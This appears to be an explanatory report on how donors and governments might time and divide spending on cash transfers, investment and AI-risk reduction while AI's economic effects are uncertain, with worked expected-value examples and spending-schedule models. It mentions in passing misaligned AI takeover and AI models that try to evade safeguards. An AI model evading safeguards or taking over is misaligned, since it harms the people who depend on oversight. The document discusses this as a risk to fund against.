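# What donors and governments should do while the economic effects of transformative AI are uncertain

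## The decision and the scenarios it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economic data do not yet show whether it is close. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe that measured use of AI has grown rapidly while the labour market has changed little. They say this could mean either that the effects are small and will stay small, or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much more extreme change.

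Anyone in charge of a large sum has to decide how to use it before knowing which view of AI's economic effects is right. Some of this money comes from AI companies. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

The decision-maker may be a government or a donor, meaning a foundation or rich person who wants to do as much good as possible. One option is to help people now, for instance by giving cash to people in extreme poverty. Another is mitigation, which means spending or rules that lower the probability of a catastrophe. A third is to invest the money so that there is more to give later, a strategy known as patient philanthropy. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the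 Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving most philanthropic money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress happen in a few years.

### Four scenarios

A scenario describes one way AI could affect growth, work and survival if the decision-maker does nothing extra. If it included the effects of a policy being considered, those effects would be counted twice, once in the scenario and again in the policy's benefits. Similarly, the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them.

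In the ordinary progress scenario, AI spreads as a useful tool while growth, wages and employment stay near their usual paths. This can happen even if AI keeps improving. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that as long as some essential tasks still need human thought, workers move to those tasks, where their labour is scarce and well paid, and this scarcity limits total output. Slow adoption also holds back output. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI could affect a fifth of the economy's tasks by 2030, but people use it on only a fifth of those, or 4% of all tasks. GDP is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and unemployment is 3.9% instead of 3.8%.

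In a widely shared boom, most people become much richer. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, model a mild version for the United States, in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and every group's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is about 16% higher than it would have been without AI's contribution. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include the most extreme version, "post-scarcity", in their range of outcomes. A donor who helps the world's poorest people needs to know whether the gains would reach them, but the US model leaves out effects abroad.

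A jobless boom also brings fast growth, but most workers lose their income. Published scenarios mostly stop short of this. In the extreme case of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, unemployment is 11.9%, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. Because 45% of the larger economy is about 60% of the economy without AI, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway, and owners of capital receive the entire gain. Office and professional workers lose badly, while wages in other occupations rise by a third. The harshest case in Dynan and colleagues has even smaller job losses. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Korinek and Suh that does include a full collapse, in which wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything, and the economy settles at growth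 of 18% a year.

The remaining scenario is a catastrophe that extra preparation could have averted. The worst kind is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Growiec and Prettner say economists should analyse post-scarcity together with extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend). Most economic models omit extinction, and Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the things their model leaves out. Growth figures may also give no warning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who mainly expects growth of 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

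A catastrophe is a reason to fund prevention only if spending could have averted it. If no spending could stop it, that favours, if anything, helping people now, because the help would reach them before the catastrophe.

Planners often let their scenarios overlap, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios. But decision calculations require a set of possible states of the world of which exactly one comes true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. This report treats its four scenarios as such a set, so a mixed future counts as the scenario it most resembles.

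### A worked illustration

A credence is the probability a person gives to a scenario. An action's expected value is its value in each scenario multiplied by the credence in that scenario, summed over all the scenarios. The standard rule for choices under uncertainty is to choose the action with the highest expected value, though *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) covers alternatives for cases such as imprecise probabilities.

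The figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates. Korinek and colleagues, Dynan and colleagues and the Government Office for Science all decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios, and published forecasts differ widely. One unit is the good done by giving a dollar in cash to someone in extreme poverty today. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* describes how the organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, initially used such transfers as the minimum standard for any grant.

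| Good done per dollar | Ordinary progress | Shared boom | Jobless boom | Avertable catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Credence* | *55%* | *20%* | *15%* | *10%* | |
| Cash transfers now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Invest and give later | 1.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Reduce risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1.50 |

For investing, the sum is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.10 × 0 = 1.66. For risk reduction, it is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5.

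The investing row varies so much because the marginal value of money, the good done by one more dollar, differs between scenarios. Part of the difference comes from the curvature of utility, which is how fast the value of extra income falls as people grow richer. Economists write this curvature as θ (theta) and make the value of an extra dollar proportional to income raised to the power −θ. At θ = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy uses θ = 1 in its global health work. A dollar for someone living on $500 a year then counts 100 times as much as a dollar for someone on $50,000, and doubling one person's income for a year counts as about $35,000, whatever their starting income. At θ = 2, the factor of 100 would be 10,000.

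When θ = 1, simple assumptions can account for the entries. In the shared boom, the fund might grow by half while the incomes of the people it will help triple, so each original dollar does 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 units of good. In the jobless boom, the fund might triple because the gains go to capital, while the incomes of the people it helps fall by half, so each dollar does 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 units. In the catastrophe, each dollar does no good because nobody is left to receive it.

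Investing has the highest expected value, but only by a small margin. If credence moves from ordinary progress to catastrophe, and c is the credence in catastrophe, the expected value of investing is 1.78 − 1.2c and that of risk reduction is 15c. The two are equal at c = 1.78 ÷ 16.2, or about 11%. A shift of one percentage point is enough to change which option is best, and experts disagree by far more than that. At c = 12%, ordinary progress still has a credence of 53%, yet the best use of the money is risk reduction, which achieves nothing if progress is ordinary.

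So the most likely scenario need not determine the best action. Even before the shift, more than half of investing's score (0.90 of 1.66) comes from a scenario with a credence of 15%. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 60%. Taking it is best if getting wet is bad enough compared with the nuisance of carrying it, but if getting wet is less bad, leaving it at home can be best, even though the outcomes are ranked in the same order and rain is still more likely than not.

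Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the point to AI timelines, which are probability distributions over when transformative AI will arrive. Ord takes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and divides it by US presidential term. The next term is the most likely, at 35%. A planner who prepared only for that term would give up any hedge against the 28% chance of an earlier arrival and any chance to benefit from a later one.

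The size of the payoffs matters as much as the credences. If a saved dollar did less than about 4.9 units of good in the jobless boom, instead of 6, risk reduction would be the better choice even with the same credences. The payoff estimate of 15 probably deserves the most suspicion, because it depends on how much money lowers the risk of an event that has never happened, and there are no past successes to check it against.

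### Time and risk

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less, whether from impatience or from the risk that they never come. Together with the terms above, it gives a simple test of whether to wait another year. Suppose investments earn r a year, recipients' incomes grow at g a year, and the discount rate is δ. Waiting a year increases the fund by r, but it reduces the value of each dollar by about θg because recipients are richer, and by a further δ because the benefits come later. Waiting is therefore better roughly when r is greater than δ + θg. With a return of 7%, a discount rate of 1% and θ = 1, waiting is better if recipients' incomes grow by 2% a year, but spending now is better if they grow by 10%, as they might in a shared boom.

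Discount rates often include a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. In an essay for Forethought, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, which corresponds to a steady hazard rate of about 4.4% a year. A book that needs five years to have any influence would then keep about 80% of the value it would have had without the risk of transformative AI arriving first, a smaller loss than talk of a race against time might suggest.

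*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes a society more impatient, which weakens its incentive to invest for the long term, including in preventing extinction. In a simple case, humanity faces the same extinction risk h every year and can expect to survive about 1/h more years. Cutting this year's risk by one percentage point then adds 0.01/h expected years, which is a full year when h is 1% but little more than a month when h is 10%.

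In the table, by contrast, risk reduction becomes more attractive the more likely one thinks catastrophe is. The two results are compatible because the table treats the danger as a single episode that good preparation ends. How much prevention is worth depends on whether AI poses that kind of danger or one that returns every year.

### Why the money should usually be divided

The advantage of investments, 1.66 against 1.5, holds only for the first dollars, so it doesn't justify putting all the money there. The marginal value of money falls as spending on any one use rises, because the best projects are funded first. Oehlsen describes the rule that follows, which is to move the next dollar to another cause whenever it would do more good there, and to stop when the last dollar in each cause does equal good.

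Oehlsen gives the example of a funder who wants to save children's lives. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, and preventive medicine costs about $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The funder would start with malaria and turn to childhood cancer in the United States only after the cheap opportunities against malaria had run out. No existing charity has enough money to exhaust those opportunities.

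The same rule applies under uncertainty, with expected good in place of good. Suppose that the expected value of another dollar for investing or for risk reduction falls by 0.01 with each million dollars already put into that use, while cash transfers stay at 1.0 because extreme poverty is too widespread for one fund to run out of people to help. A fund of $10 million should then invest all of it. A fund of $100 million should invest $58 million and spend $42 million on reducing risk, at which point the last dollar in each has an expected value of 1.08. A fund of $150 million should invest $66 million, spend $50 million on reducing risk and give $34 million in cash transfers.

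These mixtures depend on diminishing returns, not just uncertainty. If returns never fell, a donor who maximised expected value would put everything into the option with the highest estimate, however uncertain the probabilities behind it. This is nearly true for small donors. In *risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013), Paul Christiano's first reaction is that one altruist's money is tiny compared with that of all philanthropists, so doubling it roughly doubles the good it does. He then allows for an exception where few others support the same causes. A foundation with $220 billion is an exception in almost any cause it chooses.

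Disagreements about when large donors should give are about how much of their budgets to spend soon and how much to save. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30–50% instead.

### Donors and governments

Even the richest donor has little money compared with the size of the economy. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person in the United States $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. The OpenAI Foundation's whole stake would cover about sixteen days of those payments. Donors therefore take the scenarios more or less as given and ask where a dollar does the most good in each.

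A government can tax, regulate and borrow on a scale that changes how likely each outcome is. In the encyclopedia's formula, the expected utility of an act A is the sum of P_A(o) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where U is the value of the outcome and P_A its probability if the decision-maker chooses A. A donor who gives out cash hardly changes these probabilities, but a government's effect on them may matter more than anything else in the formula. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep the total income of office and professional workers where it would have been without AI and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. That would turn something like a jobless boom into something like a shared one, though Korinek and colleagues add that transfers on this scale in response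 to technological change have no precedent. "We have agency over which future is likely to materialize," says Peter McCrory, a co-author, in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

A government also needs a measure of how good each scenario is for the people living in it, which the donor's table doesn't include. The shared boom has the lowest payoff for a saved dollar of any scenario except catastrophe, because people in it need help least. A government would be wrong to treat that payoff of 0.5 as a reason to avoid the boom.

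The two overlap somewhat, because donors can pay for research and advocacy that governments act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to build technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate and monitor AI, and advises funders to support research that reduces the uncertainties on which decisions depend. The illustration gives a rough idea of what such research could be worth. A donor who knew the scenario in advance would invest in the first and third, give cash in the second and reduce risk in the fourth. The expected value would be 3.26 per dollar, nearly twice the 1.66 available without that knowledge. Real research would provide only part of that gain, and its results might arrive after the decision.

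Waiting to see what happens has the same drawback. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that a government that waits can aim its policies at problems the public actually has. But it takes time to understand a problem and longer to pass laws, and much of the policy debate about the surge of Chinese imports into the United States took place after the damage had set in. If the gains from AI go mainly to owners of capital, those owners may be powerful enough to block some remedies by the time a government acts. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest starting some programmes on a small scale now, or passing laws with automatic triggers, such as one that requires the government to buy shares once capital's share of income passes a set level. An economic trigger would not help against a catastrophe that happens while growth and employment still look normal, so donors and governments have to fund prevention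 before those figures change.

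## The view that donors should spend most of their money before transformative AI

Safety research helps only if it exists before the systems that need it, and a law on AI development has to pass before the development happens. For donors who care mainly about such preparation, money still invested when transformative AI arrives is too late to be useful, however much it has earned. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a passage that a reader quotes under Manifund's essay, thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend down their charitable money as fast as they can. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for shareholders in AI companies, makes the slightly weaker recommendation that they sell now and give away most of the equity they plan to donate.

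The argument for starting to spend now assumes that there is a deadline and that preparation takes time as well as money, so a large grant made late cannot replace a smaller one made earlier. Without the second assumption, a donor who knew the date could invest until the last year and then spend everything.

Some evidence for that premise comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which reviews ten years of its grants. The funder supported MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. It also supported Redwood Research, whose early work on keeping control of AI models that try to evade safeguards now continues at institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone who wanted those people and methods in 2025 had to start funding them years earlier.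 However, a funder choosing examples from its own record will choose successes, and nobody knows how much would have happened without the grants. Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety work more productive, and that it was still catching up in 2025.

*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and field-building, applies the point to politics. Organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and journalists, and money that arrives after an election or a legislative session cannot influence it. The essay also predicts that the largest new funders will give late. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion but set no time frame, and Anthropic's employees will have to wait some months after a stock market listing before they can sell shares. Smaller donors who can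 give now would decide which organisations exist for the big funders to expand. On similar reasoning, one household that had given away half its income since 2014 drew on savings to give 81% in 2025, according to its account on the EA Forum Podcast.

If a great deal of money arrives later, each later dollar will do less. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* says that donors concerned with AI safety have tens of billions of dollars and spend hundreds of millions a year. It estimates that they spend only about $10 million a year on influencing US policy, while figures in the AI industry have announced more than $100 million to fight regulation. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that some grantmakers are already raising their spending to make the coming increase less abrupt. Shares in AI companies will probably rise most if AI advances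 quickly, so donors who hold them would be richest when they have the least time left to use the money.

One argument against spending early is that donors will know more if they wait. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that $1 for the best project today does as much good as $1.70 for a similar project next year. A donor who waits may find a better project, so perhaps $1.40 of uncommitted money next year would do as much good as $1 today. Waiting then makes sense if the money can earn more than 40% in the year, whereas it would have to earn more than 70% if the donor expected to learn nothing. Another commenter replies that much of what donors know next year will come from this year's grants. That is a good reason for someone to fund experiments now, but a weaker reason for any particular donor to do so, since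 donors can often learn from each other's results.

A shortage of cash may not be the main obstacle either. One sceptical commenter thinks Coefficient Giving could already spend ten times as much as it does, and blames excessive caution and trouble expanding its grantmaking. *We need unhobbled donors* says good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. Spending most of a large fund early therefore requires enough people to find and judge projects, who also take time to train.

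### Early work on timing

The first people to study this question carefully reached more mixed conclusions, partly because they thought AI was decades away. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Early research on a specific risk might address the wrong problem, or one others would have solved anyway. Ord thought such work could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later.

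Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Ord lists changing a movement's direction, improving the skills of people and organisations, and recruiting. An hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more researchers at the end won't finish it. Ord therefore planned to build general capacity for a decade or so and then concentrate on specific research. When he wrote, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. Someone who now expects it within a few years can accept all of Ord's reasoning and still conclude that it is time for specific research.

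Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that an early arrival deserves more attention than its probability suggests. Many people will have a chance to prepare for AI that comes late, but only those working now can prepare for AI that comes soon. Cotton-Barratt compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L). The ratio of their values is

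v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work it will eventually receive. The last ratio is inverted because extra work does less good on a problem that gets a lot of work anyway. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so work on the early case was worth roughly three times as much, although the early case was far less likely. In a second model, where today's work attracts more work later, the advantage reversed and work on the late case was worth half as much again. The individual estimates varied enormously. Combining the lowest ones in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150.

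### A two-date illustration

A small model shows what the argument depends on. Its numbers are illustrative. A donor has one unit of money, spends a share s before transformative AI arrives and invests the rest, which grows by a factor G. Spending an amount x at either date does √x of good, so four times the money does twice the good. There is a probability q that later money still helps. The expected value is

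V = √s + q√(G(1 − s))

At the best split, the last dollar does equal good at both dates, which means that 1/(2√s) = q√G / (2√(1 − s)). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives (1 − s)/s = q²G, and therefore

s = 1/(1 + q²G)

With q = 0.5 and G = 1.5, q²G is 0.375 and the donor should spend 73% now. The chance q is squared because the good done rises with the square root of spending. If there were no growth and later money were half as likely to help, the last dollar at each date would do equal good when later spending was a quarter of present spending.

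Small errors in the share spent now lose little value. A donor who spent 50% now would still get 97% of the best possible value, but one who spent only 5% would get 70%. The growth factor, G, matters more. In the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Davidson call returns of 10 to 100 times plausible. With q still at 0.5, the best share to spend now falls to 29% at G = 10 and 4% at G = 100. The best share also depends on the assumption that good rises with the square root of spending. If good rises with x^0.3 instead, so that returns diminish faster, the best share at G = 10 is about 50%.

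The model can also include other donors' money. If they will spend an amount A on the same things at the later date, the best share to spend now becomes (1 + A/G)/(1 + q²G), up to a maximum of 100%. At G = 10 and q = 0.5, this share rises from 29% to 57% if others will spend as much as this donor's whole fund could grow to, and to 100% if they will spend two and a half times as much. Expected later spending by others is therefore a strong reason for small donors to give now, but a much weaker one for a foundation so large that most of the later money would be its own.

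### Cook and Corlouer's model

Donors spend their budgets over many years, and nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Cook and Corlouer (2022) model this situation in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and wants a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers and governments, and saving.

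With x for yearly research spending and y for yearly influence spending, the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change as follows when Cook's best guesses are in place:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t) × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling research spending in a year raises that year's new research by only 23%. Two years at $100 million each therefore produce about 60% more research than one year at $200 million, which is the model's main reason not to save all the money and spend it at the end. Research slowly goes out of date, losing half its value in about 23 years. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, because the companies a funder has influence over may stop being the ones that matter. The term I^0.3 appears because existing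 influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor c(t) represents competition. Cook guesses that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence together make up preparedness:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ controls how easily research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at very negative values whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. Cook chose 0.3, reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it without influencing developers.

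If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Cook and Corlouer's post prints only the denominator of the formula for the chance of success. That denominator is always greater than 1, so it cannot be a probability. The correct curve is S-shaped. Extra preparedness adds little at first, then a lot around S₀, where the chance is 50%, and then little again. The curve's steepness, l, and the chance of success if AGI arrived now define the difficulty. In the easy case, the chance is 25% and l is 0.20; in the medium case, 10% and 0.10; in the hard case, 4% and 0.05. By these figures, reaching a 50% chance takes about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

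The funder doesn't know the arrival date, so the last step averages the chance of success over the AI timeline p(t):

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

The discount rate d is 2% a year and accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the work useless. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% far too high for that risk, and a lower rate would favour slower spending. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U. At every moment on that schedule, the last dollar does equal good whether it goes to research, influence or savings, and no money remains at the end of the planning period. In the model, money left over after AGI has no value of its own.

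### What the model recommends

Under most of the best schedules, donors spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, compared with the 1% to 3% that donors were spending at the time. The table gives the average yearly spending rate for 2022 to 2030 and, in brackets, how much the best schedule improves U over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
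|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The bottom row shows ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. In one passage, they also put the gain in the middle case at about 30%, twice the figure in their table.

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI will probably come by 2030, because the funder has little time to get off the flat part of the curve. If AGI is decades away, the funder should save instead, to accumulate enough to reach the steep part later. A funder with little money also does better to save for that reason, while one with ten times the standard budget should spend a much higher share each year.

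These rates amount to spending most of the money before AGI only if AGI comes soon. If capital grows by 15% a year, which is between the model's starting and eventual growth rates, a fund spending 35% a year would shrink to about a sixth of its size in eight years, while a fund spending 12% would grow by about a quarter.

Cook later tested fixed spending rules on random combinations of values for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best rule with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are above what donors were spending, but well below the headline figure of 35%. Cook warns that the test used few samples. The choice of schedule may matter less than the range of rates suggests, because the best schedule is generally only 5% to 15% better than spending just the investment growth each year.

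Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative model in which the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use them up on direct work that soon loses its value. If the median arrival date for transformative AI is 2040 or 2050, the funder should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first. With a median of 2030, the figure is 5% to 10%. This supports early grants that train people and build organisations much more than early grants for work that will soon be obsolete. In the model, the greatest effort comes after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the chance of arrival is falling. The same forum commenter found this so odd that it might be a reason to reject the model.

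### A late warning

Donors might get clear notice that AGI is close, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. If the warning comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of its money in that time, U is 36% higher than with no warning. If it comes a year ahead and the funder can spend 20%, U is 56% higher.

A warning raises the best rate of spending beforehand, even though these gains seem to be a reason to keep a reserve. This is probably because of Cook's guesses about the final months. Cook assumes that last-minute research rises with spending to the power of 0.05, so doubling the money adds less than 4%. Doubling the research that already exists adds 23%, because the few people able to help in an emergency have more to build on. A modest sum is therefore enough to benefit from the warning if there has been a lot of preparation. Someone who expects AI systems to do good safety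 research for hire in those months should use a much higher exponent on spending, and would then want a larger reserve.

### Limits and outdated inputs

The model has around 40 inputs for the user to set, and Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model can also fail to find the best spending schedule. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest omission is research by people the funder doesn't pay. Universities and AI companies might solve part of the problem anyway, which would make the funder's schedule matter less, particularly if AGI is a long way off.

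In the model, spending cannot change when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer doubted that donors could delay it much, at least if it was coming soon. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab whose choices affect the date. When the lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, AGI arrives in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is less than proportional because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. The extra months are valuable in that model because safety knowledge improves during them. Paying for laws that slow development would therefore make safety research more valuable, and the best budget might include more spending on both.

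Several inputs from 2022 are now out of date. The starting budget of $4 billion assumed that about 15% of the wealth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, would go to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after Cook and Corlouer published, held $17 billion of the movement's $32.3 billion. Without his share, 15% would have been $2.3 billion. The starting growth rate of 20% also relied on his fortune, and leaving it out reduces the growth since 2015 to 6% or 7% a year. When Cook and Corlouer tried lower growth rates, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what donors were spending.

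Two other changes, a bigger budget and less time, would probably raise the model's recommended spending rate above its 2022 level. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment is six times the model's starting budget, although some of it will go to other causes. Cook and Corlouer's middle case used a median arrival date of 2040, from the forecasting site Metaculus, but the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord divides by presidential term gives about a 63% chance of arrival before 2033.

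### What better timelines are worth

Because the best spending rate depends so much on when transformative AI arrives, a funder might pay for better forecasts before deciding. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates how much they would improve U by comparing two forecasts, with median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. If a funder was nearly certain of the later forecast, then came to accept the earlier one and changed its spending to match, U would rise by about 35% in the main model and 45% in the alternative model. A change of mind in the other direction would raise U by about 20% in the main model and 18% in the alternative.

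Changing a funder's credence in either view by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing, and even going from 40% to 60% gains very little. A funder who is already unsure has a spending schedule that suits both possibilities fairly well. Forecasting therefore helps most when it corrects a donor who is confident and wrong. Cook is inconsistent about which kind of confidence is worse. In the examples, it is worse to be wrongly sure of a late arrival, but in the list of findings, the people who gain most from changing their minds are those wrongly sure of an early one, especially when safety is hard.

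### Dickens's two models

Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about when to give, has published two models with very different answers. In the older one, from the 2021 essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donors get value equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

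With a median AGI arrival date of 2050, donors' spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median 100 years away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, they spend only 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, proposes a simpler rule for a personal fund. A donor who knew when transformative AI would arrive would give the same amount every year until then, as a compromise between the compounding benefits of early gifts and the better information available for later ones. A donor who thinks five years and ten years equally likely should spread half the fund evenly over five years and the other half over ten. The donor would then give 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next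 five. If transformative AI arrives after five years, a quarter of the fund remains unspent.

Under this rule, a donor whose median forecast for AGI is seven years away would give about 20% of their money in the first year, compared with one-seventh (14%) if they knew it would arrive in exactly seven years. The share is higher because the chance of a very early arrival raises the average more than the chance of a late one lowers it. For example, if AGI were equally likely to arrive in three years or eleven, the first gift would be 21%. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, because every year without AGI changes the forecast.

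The difference in timelines explains only part of the gap between 5% and 20%. If the 2026 rule used a median timeline of ten years, with the same relative uncertainty, the first-year figure would fall to about 14%. The rule also ignores investment returns. Dickens expects returns of about 5% a year after inflation, which would barely change the result, but a commenter expects much higher returns from funds that bet on AI.

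Most of the remaining gap probably comes from different assumptions about the value of money after AI arrives. Under the 2026 rule, money is worth nothing by then, as if q were zero in the two-date illustration. In the older model, donors who spend a dollar on research give up the chance to enjoy it if humanity survives. An early draft of that model left this value out and only minimised the chance of extinction. In that draft, donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade, and under some conditions they spent everything. Dickens thought this made the question trivial, because donors who can buy only safety research will buy a lot of it. MacAskill and Davidson deny that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. If they are right, 20% a year is too high a starting point even for a donor who expects AI within seven years.

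## The view that large donors should invest now and give during the transition

The case for investing charitable money and giving it later predates the current debate about AI. The economist Philip Trammell developed it in papers from about 2020. It begins with the observation that most people prefer to have things sooner, so borrowers have to pay savers interest to wait. A donor who cares as much about people living in 2100 as about people alive today earns that interest without minding the wait.

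Under the earlier test, waiting another year is better when r is greater than δ + θg. In standard growth theory, ordinary savers bring the interest rate to about ρ + θg, where ρ is their impatience and g is the growth of their incomes. Substituting this for r cancels the growth terms and leaves the condition ρ > δ. A donor who is less impatient than the market should therefore invest. The growth terms cancel only if the people the donor wants to help are getting richer about as fast as savers are. If the recipients' incomes are growing much faster than savers' incomes, even a very patient donor may do better to give now.

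### How much a patient donor spends

Patient donors still spend something every year. The best rate comes from the theory of saving that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Let θ now measure how fast the good done by a dollar falls as the fund spends more in a year. If r and δ stay constant, the fund should spend the same fraction of its money every year:

spending rate = (δ + (θ − 1)r)/θ

At θ = 1, the spending rate equals δ, whatever the return. A donor with a discount rate of 1% then spends 1% of the fund a year. If investments return 5%, the fund grows by about 4% a year and is some 50 times as large after a century. One year's spending is then about half the original gift. With the same return and discount rate, the donor should spend 3% a year at θ = 2. At θ = 0.5, the formula gives minus 3%, so no best rate exists, because the donor would always do better to wait a little longer.

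Even a donor with no impatience has a discount rate above zero, because saved money may never be used as the donor intended. The fund's later trustees may adopt different goals (value drift), a government may seize the money or tax it away (expropriation), or humanity may go extinct. Each of these risks acts as a hazard rate, and the rates add up. If they total 1% a year, the fund has a 37% chance of still serving its original purpose after a century. If they total 4%, the chance is below 2%. Plans to save for centuries therefore depend on small hazard rates that are very hard to estimate.

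Extinction differs from the other two hazards because the donor can pay to reduce it. Suppose a small fund can buy a permanent proportional cut in a constant yearly extinction risk. If the fund waits a year, it grows by a fraction r, but there is a probability h that extinction comes first. Waiting is better as long as r exceeds h, which it does on all but the highest estimates of h. But this result assumes that the risk is the same every year. If most of the risk falls in one short period, a donor who waits for a better return can miss the only years when the money would have helped.

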